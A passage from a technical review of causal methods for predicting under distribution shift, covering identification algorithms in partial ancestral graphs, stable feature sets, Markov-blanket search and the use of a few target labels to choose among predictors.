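Since X2 is independent of E and X3 given X1 and Y, the last factor is P(X2 | X1, Y). Summing over E leaves P(X3, Y)·P(X2 | X1, Y), and dividing by its sum over Y gives the same predictor as the full graph did, so the circle at X3 again doesn't affect the result.

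Without E, the PAG has X1 ∘→ Y, and X1 → X2 is invisible. Y and X2 are then both possible descendants of X1 and in its possible c-component, so the criterion fails for both. Splitting the problem does not help, and CIDP returns failure. The twin models show that failure is the correct result for Z = {X2, X3}. They also rule out every smaller choice of Z, because in each case setting X1 affects Y differently in the two models.

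An expert who knows that X1 does not cause Y can remove both obstacles with data from a single environment. The edge between X1 and Y becomes X1 ↔ Y, so Y is no longer a possible descendant of X1. The edge X1 → X2 also becomes visible, because the path X3 ∘→ Y ↔ X1 now ends in an arrowhead at X1, Y is a collider on that path and a parent of X2, and X3 has no edge to X2. The derivation then works as before. In the aspirin example, knowing that aspirin does not cause lung cancer would be enough, provided the rest of the graph is right.

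### How large the errors are

Subbaswamy and Saria fit the interventional predictor to the pooled data in two regressions. They first regress X2 on Y and X1, which gives X1 a coefficient of −1, and use this to remove the effect of X1 from X2. The result, X1 + X2, equals 0.2·Y plus noise. They then regress Y on this new variable and X3. The first regression needs to include Y because otherwise the coefficient on X1 would also reflect X1's association with Y through U, and would be about −0.85. At prediction time the model needs only the features.

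The mean squared errors below follow from the equations, with every predictor fitted to equal amounts of data from α = 4 and α = 8.

| Predictor | α = −5 | α = 0 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X3} | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Interventional | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Regression on all features | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.43 |

The interventional predictor explains about half the variance of Y. Its error is exactly constant because the joint distribution of Y, X3 and X1 + X2 does not involve α. The aspirin example has no variable whose joint distribution with Y is fixed in this way, so the predictor's error there could change between hospitals.

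The regression on all features is the most accurate of the three when α is between about 1.5 and 12, an interval that extends well beyond the range of the training environments. It is less accurate than {X3} when α is below −1 or above 14.7. If every value of α from −5 to 17 were equally likely, the regression's average error would be 0.18, which is lower than that of {X3} but higher than that of the interventional predictor. If α stayed between 0 and 12, the regression's average error would be 0.07. The case for a stable predictor therefore depends on how much the analyst expects α to change.

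Unlike {X3}, the interventional predictor also relies on the mechanism of X2 staying fixed. Suppose the effect of X1 on X2 weakened from −1 to −0.5, as it might if hospitals switched to a weaker painkiller. At α = 8, the interventional predictor's error would rise from 0.127 to 0.68, while the error of {X3} would stay at 0.26. An analyst who considered such a change possible should declare X2 mutable as well. The predictor P(Y | do(X1, X2), X3) then equals P(Y | X3), so it no longer improves on {X3}.

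Outside linear models, she has to estimate distributions such as P(X2 | Y, X1), which may involve many variables. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that any flexible learning method can estimate the terms of the formula. The data must still cover the relevant combinations of values. For example, if no cancer patient in the source hospitals took aspirin, she can't estimate from the records how often such patients have chest pain. Jaber and colleagues add that longer formulas may require more data and that naive estimation makes this worse. They cite a more efficient estimator for effects without conditioning features and leave extending it to the conditional case for future work.

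### What a failure proves

When an identification algorithm fails, either no formula exists or the algorithm could not find one that does. An algorithm that fails only in the first case is complete. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim addressed completeness for distributions of the form P(Y | do(M)), without conditioning features, in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (2019). Predictors usually condition on features as well. For these conditional distributions, Subbaswamy and Saria used the 2019 version of CIDP, which came without a proof of completeness, so their procedure might have missed some usable predictors.

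Jaber and colleagues proved in 2022 that the revised CIDP is complete. Whenever it fails, the class includes at least one graph in which the observed distribution does not determine the answer. An analyst whose query fails therefore knows that another algorithm would not help. She needs more data, more background knowledge or a stronger assumption, or she may settle for bounds.

The proof depends on a known criterion for showing that an effect has no formula in a particular graph. In *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, Chen and Mooij (2026) report that some published criteria of this kind appear to be imprecise, and they leave completeness for conditional effects open in their own, more general setting. This is some reason for caution in treating CIDP's failure to return a formula as proof that none exists. The formulas CIDP does return are unaffected,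 because their validity rests on a separate argument.

Their setting allows for selection bias, which earlier work on PAGs had assumed away. If hospital records include only patients sick enough to be admitted, their algorithm tries to identify the effect of an intervention among admitted patients from those records alone. The algorithm is complete for effects without conditioning features when the PAG comes only from independence tests. For graphs that also include certain kinds of background knowledge, or context variables that are fixed rather than random, they prove that its formulas are correct but not that it finds one whenever one exists. The second case applies to an analyst who uses the exogeneity of E to orient edges. This makes no difference in the four-variable example, because the tests alone establish the marks that the derivation uses.

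Background knowledge can cause unnecessary failures. *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs* (2025) considers partial graphs that include background knowledge but assume no unmeasured common causes. In one of its examples, setting X does not alter the distribution of Y given Z, so the answer is P(Y | Z). A direct translation of CIDP to these graphs still fails, because it stops when the intervention on X cannot be replaced with an observation of X.

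In *Do-calculus When the True Graph Is Unknown*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo (2015) instead use SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Jaber and colleagues mention this work as an alternative but do not compare the two methods.

CIDP also takes the PAG as correct, and Jaber and colleagues assume perfectly accurate independence tests. With real data, weak tests can produce several candidate graphs with different edges. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) gives conditions under which an effect is identifiable in all such candidates simultaneously. It assumes no unmeasured common causes, so it does not directly cover a case like X1 ↔ Y.

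### The full I-SPEC procedure

Subbaswamy and Saria's I-SPEC procedure combines the steps described so far. The analyst learns the pooled PAG, declares the mutable variables M, and checks each subset of the features against Zhang's criterion. If a subset passes, she keeps its ordinary conditional predictor. If it fails, she runs CIDP on P(Y | do(M), Z), where Z is the subset with any members of M removed, and keeps the formula if CIDP finds one. She then compares the predictors she kept on held-out source data.

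Subbaswamy and Saria claim that this procedure subsumes methods for finding stable feature sets, such as those of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues and of Magliacane and colleagues. They argue that, under faithfulness, any feature set that makes Y independent of E also passes Zhang's criterion, so I-SPEC finds every set those methods could find from the same data. They add that I-SPEC also finds predictors like P(Y | do(X1), X2, X3), which are not the conditional distribution of Y given any feature set.

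The claim compares the predictors that each method can consider, given perfect tests. It does not imply that I-SPEC will predict better from a finite sample, where an error in the learned graph may invalidate a formula that depends on several edges. The comparison also leaves out the unlabelled target data that the method of Magliacane and colleagues can use, and assumes that M contains only variables whose mechanisms differ between the sources. In the earlier chain X1 → Y → X3, the invariance test accepted {X1, X3}, but I-SPEC would rightly reject that set if the analyst declared X3 mutable.

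### The hospital mortality study

Subbaswamy and Saria tested I-SPEC on the intensive-care records described earlier, with 16,608 patients at hospital 1, 5,621 at hospital 2 and 2,558 at hospital 3. Of the 18 features, 17 came from the first 24 hours of care and are the inputs to an established severity score. The other was the simulated time of laboratory tests. Death was associated with morning tests at hospital 1, had no association with test time at hospital 2, and was associated with night tests at hospital 3.

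The three models whose AUROCs appear in earlier sections were logistic regressions that Subbaswamy and Saria trained at hospital 1 and evaluated on held-out patients from each hospital, over 100 random splits. Compared with using all the features, guarding against shifts in test time and admission type lowered the median AUROC by 0.05 at the training hospital and raised it by 0.01 and 0.02 at the other two. These gains are small, given that the simulation completely reversed one association at hospital 3. The model that guarded against every shift had an AUROC at least 0.10 lower at all three hospitals than the model that guarded against only two, so the choice of which variables to treat as mutable mattered more than the decision to seek stability at all.

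The study gives little evidence about interventional prediction in particular. Both stable models were logistic regressions that left out test time and admission type. They appear to be ordinary conditional predictors, with no factor corresponding to P(X2 | Y, X1). Among the paper's experiments, only the four-variable simulation shows an advantage for an interventional formula.

None of the hospitals was truly unseen, either. Subbaswamy and Saria fitted the models at hospital 1 but learned the graph from the pooled records of all three hospitals, including the deaths at hospitals 2 and 3. The graph used to determine which features were safe therefore already reflected how the hospitals differed. A stricter test would use two hospitals to learn the graph and choose the mutable variables, then evaluate the model at the third.

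## Proving stability from independence tests without a graph

In the hospital mortality study, Subbaswamy and Saria learned the graph from records that included deaths at all three hospitals. Magliacane and colleagues address a harder case, in which the target environment has features but no labels. Their method runs the independence tests that the data allow and checks whether the results prove that a given feature set is stable, without committing to a graph.

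Let C1 be the context variable that is 0 in the source environments and 1 in the target. Testing directly whether Y is independent of C1 given a feature set would require comparing Y's distribution at C1 = 0 and C1 = 1. Y is not recorded in the target, so the analyst has to infer this independence from other independences that she can test.

| Independence | Can she test it? |
|---|---|
| Does not involve Y | Yes, on the pooled data |
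| Involves Y, with C1 among the variables held fixed | Yes, on the source data |
| Involves Y, without C1 held fixed | No |

The last row contains the independence she wants, between Y and C1. The middle row relies on the earlier assumption that every independence involving Y in the sources also holds in the target. If Y and X3 are independent given X1 in the source data, then by this assumption they are also independent given X1 in the target, so they are independent given X1 and C1. If they are dependent given X1 in the source data, they are dependent for at least one value of C1, and so dependent given X1 and C1. A test on the source data therefore shows whether X1 and C1 separate Y from X3 in the graph that covers both source and target. This is Proposition 1 of Magliacane and colleagues, and it holds for any independence statement that includes Y and leaves out C1.

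### Two kinds of bias

A predictor fitted to the source data can differ from the best possible predictor in the target, and its total bias is the sum of two parts. **Transfer bias** arises when the relation between Y and the chosen features changes between source and target. **Incomplete-information bias** arises when the analyst leaves out features that would have helped.

We can see the trade-off in the earlier chain X1 → Y → X3, where a drug raises X3 by 5 in the target. The best predictor in the target would use both features, adjust for the drug's effect on X3, and have a mean squared error of 0.2.

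| Features | Unavoidable error | Added by transfer bias | Added by incomplete information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| X1, X3 | 0.2 | 16 | 0 | 16.2 |

If the drug raised X3 by d instead of 5, transfer bias would add 0.64d² to the second predictor's error. For any d below about 1.1, that is less than the 0.8 that ignoring X3 adds to the first predictor's error, so the unstable set would be the better choice.

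With a stable set, the transfer bias is zero. Magliacane and colleagues infer that the predictor's error is then the same in the target as in the sources, but this needs a further condition. In the wound infection example, suppose the infection rates of 30 per cent for diabetic patients and 5 per cent for others hold everywhere. The squared error of the predicted probability averages 0.21 for diabetic patients and 0.0475 for others. The average error therefore nearly doubles, from 0.08 at a hospital where 20 per cent of patients are diabetic to 0.145 at one where 60 per cent are, even though the relation is the same at both. Because the target's features are available, the analyst can correct for this by weighting the source errors to match the target's mix of patients.

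### Three tests that prove a set stable

Magliacane and colleagues give an example in which three test results are enough. Suppose C1 marks mice in which experimenters have knocked out gene A, and C2 marks mice in which they have knocked out gene B. The sources are ordinary mice and gene-B mice, with X1, Y and X3 all recorded. In the target, the gene-A mice, Y is missing. Tests on the source data find that

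1. C2 and Y are dependent;
2. C2 and Y are independent given X1;
3. C2 and X3 are independent given Y.

The first two results show that X1 separates C2 from Y, so X1 must be a non-collider between them. Since no measured variable causes a context variable, the only possibility is C2 → X1 → Y. The third result concerns X3, and the following table shows what the results and assumptions exclude.

| Excluded edge | Reason |
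|---|---|
| C2 → Y | X1 would not separate C2 from Y |
| X1 ↔ Y | Knowing X1 would open C2 → X1 ↔ Y |
| C2 → X3, X1 → X3 | C2 would reach X3 by a route that Y does not block |
| X3 → Y, X3 ↔ Y | Y would be a collider between X1 and X3, so knowing Y would link C2 to X3 |
| X3 → X1, X3 ↔ X1 | X1 would be a collider, and knowing its effect Y would link C2 to X3 |
| C1 → Y | Assumed: the change from source to target has no direct effect on Y |

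The JCI assumptions supply the edge C1 ↔ C2 and rule out unmeasured common causes of a context variable and a measured one. What remains is

```
In every graph:     C1 ↔ C2,  C2 → X1,  X1 → Y
Present or absent:  C1 → X1,  C1 → X3,  Y → X3
```

The three optional edges give eight graphs, and X1 separates C1 from Y in all of them. The routes C1 → X1 → Y and C1 ↔ C2 → X1 → Y both pass through X1 as a non-collider, so conditioning on X1 closes them. The only other possible route, C1 → X3 ← Y, is closed if X3 is left out of the feature set. The analyst can therefore use {X1} without knowing whether the knockout of gene A affects X1, X3, both or neither.

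The third test is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve X1, but without it, the graph could contain C1 → X3 → Y. That graph fits the first two results because holding C1 fixed in the source data blocks any influence through X3. However, the knockout would change Y among mice with the same X1. Including X3 as a feature isn't a safe precaution either, since doing so fails in some of the eight graphs.

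### Ranking, proving and abstaining

Nobody has to work out such arguments by hand for each new problem. Magliacane and colleagues pass the test results and assumptions to a logic solver, a program that searches for graphs satisfying a list of rules. Their procedure is:

1. Estimate the prediction error of every feature set on the source data, and rank the sets from best to worst.
2. Ask the solver whether the best set is stable.
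3. If the solver proves that it is, fit a predictor with that set and stop. Otherwise go on to the next set.
4. If no set passes, make no prediction.

Disproving stability is different from failing to prove it, although the procedure moves on in both cases. The verdicts for the mice, based on only the three results above, are as follows.

| Feature set | Graphs in which it is stable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
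| {X1, X3} | 6 of 8 | Undecided |
| {X3} | 0 of 8 | Disproved |
| {X1} | 8 of 8 | Proved |

{X1, X3} fails in the two graphs that contain both C1 → X3 and Y → X3, because X3 is then a collider between the knockout and Y. More tests could show whether the set is stable. If C2 and X3 are dependent in the source data, Y must affect X3. The analyst can then test C1 against X3 given X1 on the pooled data, since this test does not involve Y. If the two are dependent, the knockout acts on X3 directly and {X1, X3} is proved unstable; otherwise, it is proved stable. The invariance test of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would accept {X1, X3} in both cases, because it uses only the source data.

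Magliacane and colleagues say that predictions from a set whose stability has been disproved will generically suffer from arbitrarily large transfer bias. The solver shows only that a path is open. How much the relation shifts depends on the strength of the effects along that path, which the independence tests don't measure.

An undecided set may be safe, so abstaining can mean giving up a set that would have predicted well. Magliacane and colleagues suggest that an analyst who must make a prediction can fall back on another method or accept the risk of a large transfer bias.

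### When the tests contradict one another

With finite data, some test results are wrong, and there may be no graph that satisfies them all. In *Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo (2014) handle such conflicts with answer-set programming, which expresses a problem as logical rules so that a general-purpose solver can find the solutions. Each test result has a weight, and the solver looks for the graph with the lowest total weight of contradicted results.

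The weights and the measure of confidence come from *Ancestral Causal Inference* (Magliacane, Claassen and Mooij, 2016). A test with p-value p and significance level α has weight |log p − log α|. With α = 0.05 and natural logarithms, a dependence with p = 0.0001 weighs 6.2, while a borderline one with p = 0.04 weighs 0.2. An independence weighs at most 3.0, at p = 1, because a high p-value may also mean that a real dependence was too weak to detect.

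The solver scores a statement such as "{X1} is stable" by taking the lowest loss among graphs in which the statement is false and subtracting the lowest loss among graphs in which it is true. With perfect tests of infinite weight, the score is plus infinity if the statement follows from the tests, minus infinity if its negation does, and zero if neither does.

Suppose that in the mouse example the dependence has p = 0.0001, the independence of C2 and Y given X1 has p = 0.5, and the independence of C2 and X3 given Y has p = 0.3. Their weights are 6.2, 2.3 and 1.8. A graph in which {X1} is stable can satisfy all three results, but any graph in which it is unstable must contradict at least one. The third result has the lowest weight, so the confidence that {X1} is stable is 1.8, the weight of the weakest step in the proof.

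Suppose that, by chance, the second test gives p = 0.03. The solver then receives a false dependence with a weight of 0.5. C2 now appears to be connected to Y given X1, and because C1 and C2 are associated, C1 does too. Any graph in which {X1} is stable must contradict the false result, so the confidence becomes −0.5, and one borderline error has changed the conclusion from proved to disproved. In practice the solver receives many more than three results, and if the false one conflicts with others of greater weight, the graph that minimizes the total weight of contradicted results will contradict the false one.

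In their experiments, Magliacane and colleagues accepted the first set with positive confidence, however small. On real data, "proved" therefore means that the weighted evidence favours stability. The probability of a wrong conclusion goes to zero as the sample grows, provided the independence tests become reliable. An analyst with a small sample could require higher confidence but would then abstain more often.

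The search takes a lot of computation. Seven variables already allow about 2.3 quadrillion ADMGs, and Magliacane and colleagues report that seven is roughly the limit on a laptop. *Ancestral Causal Inference* searches only over which variables are ancestors of which, leaving about six million structures for seven variables. With tests that conditioned on at most one variable, it took 1.03 seconds on average, compared with 716 seconds for the method of Hyttinen and colleagues. But ancestral relations alone don't determine stability. If X1 causes Y, an additional unmeasured common cause of the two doesn't change the ancestral relations but can make {X1} unstable. Rantanen, Hyttinen and Järvisalo later sped up the full search with branch and bound, which discards whole groups of graphs once it is clear that none of them can be optimal. Magliacane and colleagues expected such advances to allow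 a few more variables, and planned to adapt FCI to handle dozens.

### Simulated systems and mice

Magliacane and colleagues tested the causal method on 200 random linear systems with three measured variables, two context variables and up to two unmeasured common causes. The baseline was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, using the feature set with the lowest source error. With 1,000 samples per environment and large interventions, the causal method gave an answer in 121 of the 200 systems and had lower errors than the baseline on those. Its advantage grew with the size of the interventions. When they scaled the interventions down to a tenth of that size, it did worse than the baseline, as comparing the two biases would suggest. Larger samples improved both methods but helped the causal method more.

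In these simulations, the target's context variable never affects Y directly, so the results show how the method performs when its strongest assumption is true. The comparison also excludes the 79 systems in which the method abstained.

The real data came from a mouse phenotyping project, with 16 blood measurements on 441 ordinary mice and about 10 mice for each of 13 gene knockouts. Magliacane and colleagues made 1,000 tasks by randomly choosing three measurements and two knockouts for each. The method abstained in 170 tasks and performed about as well as the baseline in the other 830. On their poster, they acknowledge that performance on real data needs to improve.

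The lack of a clear gain has at least two possible explanations. One is that the tests miss many real effects and wrongly indicate independence, because a comparison of 10 mutants with 441 ordinary mice reaches the 5 per cent level only if the means differ by about 0.6 standard deviations. That could also explain why the method abstained less often than in the simulations, although the tasks differ in other ways too. The other possible explanation is that each task has only two measured variables besides Y, and Y is chosen at random, which makes it hard to defend the assumption that the knockout has no direct effect on Y.

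### Searching only the Markov blanket

In *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021) try to remove the limit on the number of variables. Their algorithm, SCTL (scalable causal transfer learning), looks for stable sets only within the Markov blanket of Y. In an ADMG, the blanket contains every variable that shares an edge with Y or is connected to Y by a path whose interior variables are all colliders.

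SCTL first estimates the blanket. If the blanket contains no context variable, SCTL uses all of it as the feature set. Otherwise, it tests whether Y is independent of the context variables given each subset of the blanket. It returns the passing subset with the lowest source error, or abstains if none passes. With 30 features and a blanket of 10, it needs on the order of a thousand tests, far fewer than an exhaustive search.

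According to the theorem behind SCTL, searching the blanket is enough to find the best stable set, but the proof establishes this only when the blanket contains no context variable. In that case, the whole blanket is stable and no feature set predicts better. Otherwise, the proof shows only that if any feature set is stable, some subset of the blanket is too. The subset it constructs contains only ancestors of Y, so it is usually not the best stable subset.

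The stronger claim is nevertheless true for a recorded context variable and perfect tests. Take any stable set Z, inside the blanket or not.

- Add all the measured ancestors of Y and of the members of Z, apart from Y and the context variable. The larger set is still stable. Colliders with an effect in Z were already open. If the context could reach some other collider that is an ancestor of Y, it could have gone on to Y along the arrows, and Z would not have been stable.
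- With unlimited data, the larger set predicts at least as well as Z.
- Within the larger set, keep only the variables that share an edge with Y or are linked to it by colliders in that set. They all belong to the blanket. Given them, neither the other variables in the set nor the context variable carries further information about Y.

The variables kept are a stable subset of the blanket that predicts at least as well as Z. A search within the blanket can therefore miss the best stable set only because of estimation errors, for example if the sample is too small to detect a weak predictor.

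### Where the target labels come from

The bigger difficulty is that SCTL's second step tests Y against the context variables, and the analyst can't run that test for C1 if C1 is constant in the source data and Y is missing in the target. Javidian and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated blanket cannot include a context variable that is constant in the source data. They suggest using some labelled target data or, failing that, a method for learning graphs with missing values.

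The mouse example shows what happens without either. Suppose the true graph contains both C1 → X3 and Y → X3, so the blanket of Y is {X1, X3, C1}. C1 is constant in the source data, so the estimated blanket is only {X1, X3}. Because this set contains no context variable, SCTL returns all of it, even though it is unstable. With the numbers from the earlier chain, the error of the predictor that uses X1 and X3 rises from 0.2 to 16.2.

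If some target labels were available, the analyst could test stability directly, which is a different and easier problem. Methods for missing data usually learn from cases in which the value is present, but here no case with C1 = 1 has a label. A continuous context variable can partly help. If the sources contain patients aged 20 to 49 and the target contains older ones, the analyst can test whether Y depends on age among the younger patients, but she has to assume that the result extends to the older ones.

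The method of Magliacane and colleagues avoids this problem by using the unlabelled target data in tests that don't involve Y, such as whether C1 is independent of X3 given X1. SCTL is fast partly because it doesn't reason from such tests.

### The diabetes and cancer data

Javidian and colleagues illustrate their approach with records of 520 people from a hospital in Bangladesh, 320 of whom had diabetes. The sources are patients under 50, and the target is those 50 or over. A model with four features (delayed healing, blurred vision, partial paresis and weakness) had a mean squared error of 0.29 on the older patients. A model with only delayed healing and partial paresis, which Javidian and colleagues identify as the stable features, had an error of 0.221.

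The two-feature model improved on the four-feature model, but it did only slightly better than predicting a probability of one half for every patient, which gives an error of exactly 0.25. The four-feature model did worse than that constant prediction.

The example also assumes a graph in which delayed healing and partial paresis contribute to diabetes, while blurred vision and weakness are its effects. If delayed healing is instead a symptom of diabetes that also becomes more common with age, it is a collider between age and diabetes, and conditioning on it would open a path between them.

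On simulated data, SCTL did about as well as the best competing methods or better. Some methods had slightly lower errors in places, but almost all of those differences were insignificant. An exhaustive search based on the method of Magliacane and colleagues crashed after 72 hours on 12 variables. With only 50 samples, SCTL sometimes learned the wrong Markov blanket, though in one such case the feature set it chose was still stable.

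The largest benchmark was a colorectal cancer dataset with 334 samples and about 400,000 features, with sex as the context variable. Javidian and colleagues first ranked the features by importance and kept the top 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications. GS and IAMB are algorithms for estimating the blanket, and AdaBoost is a standard classifier that combines many weak ones.

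| Features kept | All features | SCTL with GS | SCTL with IAMB | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.9 | 87.5 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| 100,000 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 96.3 | 96.9 |

The choice of blanket algorithm affected the results more than anything causal did. With GS, SCTL did worse than a model using all the features, and with IAMB it matched AdaBoost, which ignores causes. In the two larger runs, IAMB left 79 and 80 features. Testing every subset of a blanket that size is infeasible, so SCTL must have returned the whole blanket without searching it for stable subsets. Javidian and colleagues also ranked the features on the complete dataset, so the target patients' diagnoses had already influenced which features were available. The benchmark shows that blanket estimation can run on a very large table, but it provides little evidence about finding stable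 sets without target labels.

### Correcting a feature instead of dropping it

Both methods discard a feature whose relation to Y has shifted, even if the shift can be estimated from unlabelled target data. In the chain X1 → Y → X3, the average of X3 − X1 is 0 in the sources and 5 in the target. If the analyst knows that Y given X1 is unchanged and that the drug adds a constant to X3, she can subtract 5 from X3 in the target and use both features. The error is then 0.2, the lowest possible, compared with 1 for the stable set {X1}.

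Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They learn a graph in which each changing mechanism has a parameter that is constant within an environment and varies between environments. They use the sources to estimate how these parameters tend to vary and the target's features to infer which values are plausible there, then average the predictions over those values. Only the parameters for Y and its direct effects matter, and the prediction uses only features in the blanket. The method can use features that a stable set must exclude, but it works only if the target resembles another draw from the same population of environments as the sources. A drug with an effect unlike anything in the sources would violate that condition.

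Similarly, *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) recovers the distribution of Y given the features in an unlabelled target by learning hidden variables behind the features. It assumes that the relevant conditional distributions in all environments, including the target, belong to a family with a limited number of parameters, and that a change in those parameters can be detected in the data.

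*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) also predicts a variable that is missing throughout the target domain, and it assumes that variable's mechanism stays the same. In one of its scenarios, a large shift changes only mechanisms outside the Markov blanket. The whole blanket is then stable, so the difficulty with X3 in the mouse example doesn't arise.

An analyst who can obtain a few target labels need not rely entirely on a proof. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies linear prediction with a collection of models that may or may not be invariant. It finds that such a collection can improve predictions and that some target data reduces the dependence on strict causal assumptions. It also finds that sampling error in both the source and the target data is too large to ignore. The guarantees of Magliacane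 and colleagues and of SCTL leave out this error because they assume unlimited data.

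## Choosing a predictor when the possible graphs disagree

Some analysts can wait for better data when the choice of safe features depends on an open circle, but others have to deploy a model now. The analyst from the earlier example, who has data only from α = 4, suspects that the mechanism of X1 may change. No feature set is stable both if X1 causes Y and if the two only share an unmeasured cause, but she can still work out how bad each mistake would be.

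### What a wrong choice costs

The mean squared errors below follow from the equations of the original model and its twin, with every predictor fitted at α = 4. The interventional predictor is 0.25·X3 + 2.55·(X1 + X2), the formula for X1 ↔ Y.

| True edge | New environment | All features | {X3} | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No change | 0.022 | 0.26 | 0.127 |
| X1 → Y | Variance of X1 rises from 0.17 to 1 | 0.022 | 1.41 | 0.40 |
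| X1 ↔ Y | α falls to −4 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.127 |

Leaving out the suspect variable, X1, can be risky. If X1 causes Y, {X3} has the largest error in the table because it doesn't account for the effect of the new variation in X1 on Y.

The interventional predictor beats {X3} in every row. It loses its guarantee if X1 causes Y, but X1 + X2 still equals 0.2·Y plus noise, so it carries information about Y. As the variance of X1 rises, the interventional predictor's error grows about a quarter as fast as {X3}'s. This advantage disappears if the mechanism of X2 may change too.

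Suppose she assigns probability p to X1 → Y and expects the change the table lists for the true graph. The regression on all features has a lower expected error than the interventional predictor if p is above 0.64. That threshold depends on the sizes of the shifts, and the calculation leaves out a third possibility, that X1 causes Y and the two also share an unmeasured cause.

### Refusing to predict

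The strictest option is to accept only a predictor that is stable in every graph of the class, and otherwise to make no prediction, as the method of Magliacane and colleagues does. Abstaining makes sense if there is an acceptable alternative to the model, such as a doctor's own judgement.

Predicting the average for everybody is not such a replacement. If X1 causes Y and its variance rises to 1, the constant prediction has an error of 1.41, the same as {X3} to two decimals. The rule also lets any one graph rule out a predictor, however unlikely that graph is. An analyst who is 99 per cent sure that X1 causes Y without a common cause would still abstain, although the regression on all features would almost certainly work well for her.

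### Letting a few target labels decide

A few labels from the new environment can settle the choice. Suppose the analyst tests the regression on all features and the regression on {X3} alone on the same labelled patients, and keeps the one with the smaller total squared error. In either of the changed environments in the table, she chooses wrongly about 8 per cent of the time with one patient, less than 2 per cent with two, and less than 0.1 per cent with four.

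She needs so few patients because the predictors' errors differ so much. If X1 ↔ Y is correct and α falls only to −1, the errors are 0.34 and 0.26, and with four patients she chooses the worse predictor 13 per cent of the time. That mistake raises the error by only 0.08.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* turns this idea into a general theory for linear regression. The analyst uses what she knows about causes to determine a collection of candidate feature sets, fits one regression per set on plentiful source data, and chooses among the regressions using a small number of target labels. A stable set is *maximal* if adding any further features would make it unstable.

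| What the analyst knows | Candidate sets |
|---|---|
| The graph and which mechanisms shift | Maximal stable sets of that graph |
| Which mechanisms shift, and a class of graphs | Maximal stable sets of every graph in the class |
| The graph, and several possible lists of shifts | Maximal stable sets for every list |
| A class of graphs and several lists | Maximal stable sets for every combination |
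| Only labelled data from several sources | Every set with the same relation to Y in all sources |
| Nothing | Every set |

For the four-variable example with one environment and X1 mutable, the second row gives three candidates instead of eight. The graph with X1 ↔ Y contributes {X3}, and the graph with X1 → Y contributes {X1, X2, X3}. The third candidate, {X1, X3}, comes from graphs in which X1 causes Y and an unmeasured variable affects both X1 and X2. The invisible edge X1 → X2 allows for such a variable. Graphs with both X1 ↔ Y and X1 → Y contribute no candidates because they have no stable set.

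If the analyst knows everything and there are no unmeasured common causes, one candidate feature set remains, containing every feature except the effects of Y whose mechanisms shift and the features those effects influence. With unmeasured common causes, as many as 2^(d/4) candidates can remain for d features even with full knowledge, which is 1,024 for 40 features.

#### The procedure and its guarantee

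The obvious way to use the labels is to keep the candidate with the smallest error on them. With N candidates and n labels, the guarantee for this choice includes a penalty proportional to √(log N / n), which may exceed the error of simply fitting a new regression to the target labels. The paper proposes a more careful procedure:

1. Fit a regression on half the target labels, ignoring the source data. Drop every candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than sampling error would explain. If none survives, return the target regression.
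2. On the other half, combine the surviving candidates into one aggregate predictor.
3. Drop the candidates whose predictions are too far from the aggregate, then form a new aggregate from the rest. Repeat until no candidate drops out or none would be left. In the first case return the aggregate, and in the second return the candidate closest to it.

Excess error means the predictor's error minus that of the best linear predictor for the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure satisfies

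```
excess error ≤ min{ C·(d + log(1/δ))/n ,  ε + Δmax + 3r }
```

The first term, in which C is a constant, is the guarantee for a regression fitted only to target labels, so bad candidates cannot make the predictor much worse than one that ignores the sources. In the second term, ε is the excess error of the best candidate, and r is the error due to having finitely many source samples. Δmax is the largest gap between the best candidate and any other candidate that the procedure might fail to reject.

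If the best candidate is good and source data are plentiful, the procedure can detect gaps of about (log N)/n, where N is now the number of candidates that survive the first step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, detecting a gap of 0.01 then takes about 100 labels, compared with about 10,000 under the guarantee for the obvious method.

No method can do fundamentally better. The paper proves that when two candidates' errors differ by Δ and there are fewer than about 1/Δ target labels, every algorithm has some case in which its excess error is at least Δ/8 with a probability that does not shrink to zero. This holds even with unlimited source data. With so few target labels, having the right feature set among the candidates therefore helps little.

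The guarantee also applies only above a minimum number of labels, roughly d·log d for d features. For the 18 features of the intensive-care study, that is about 50 times an unknown constant. This minimum does not depend on the desired accuracy, whereas fitting a new regression takes ten times as many labels to cut the excess error to a tenth.

#### When knowing about invariance pays

A simulation in the paper has two causes of Y and two effects of Y, with noise of variance 1 throughout. In the target, both causes and the first effect shift by an amount t, while the second effect keeps its mechanism. The errors are

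- 1 for the two causes;
- 1/2 for the two causes and the second effect, which is the best stable set;
- 1/3 + t²/9 for all four features.

Using all the variables is therefore best for shifts below about 1.22. Suppose two source environments differ only in the first cause. All eight sets containing that cause then pass the invariance test. Invariant causal prediction keeps only their intersection, the first cause, and its error grows with t because the second cause shifts too. If we instead keep all eight sets, the best stable set is among them, and we can use target labels to identify it.

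The simulation used four or eight target labels. For small shifts, the procedure chose all four features. For large shifts, it chose the best stable set, even when the collection contained all 16 feature sets. For medium shifts with four labels, it did worse than the best stable set, and larger collections generally widened the gap. The paper concludes that causal knowledge helps most under large shifts, but in this simulation the choice of collection mattered most under medium shifts, which were large enough to do harm but too small for four labels to reveal which sets were unstable.

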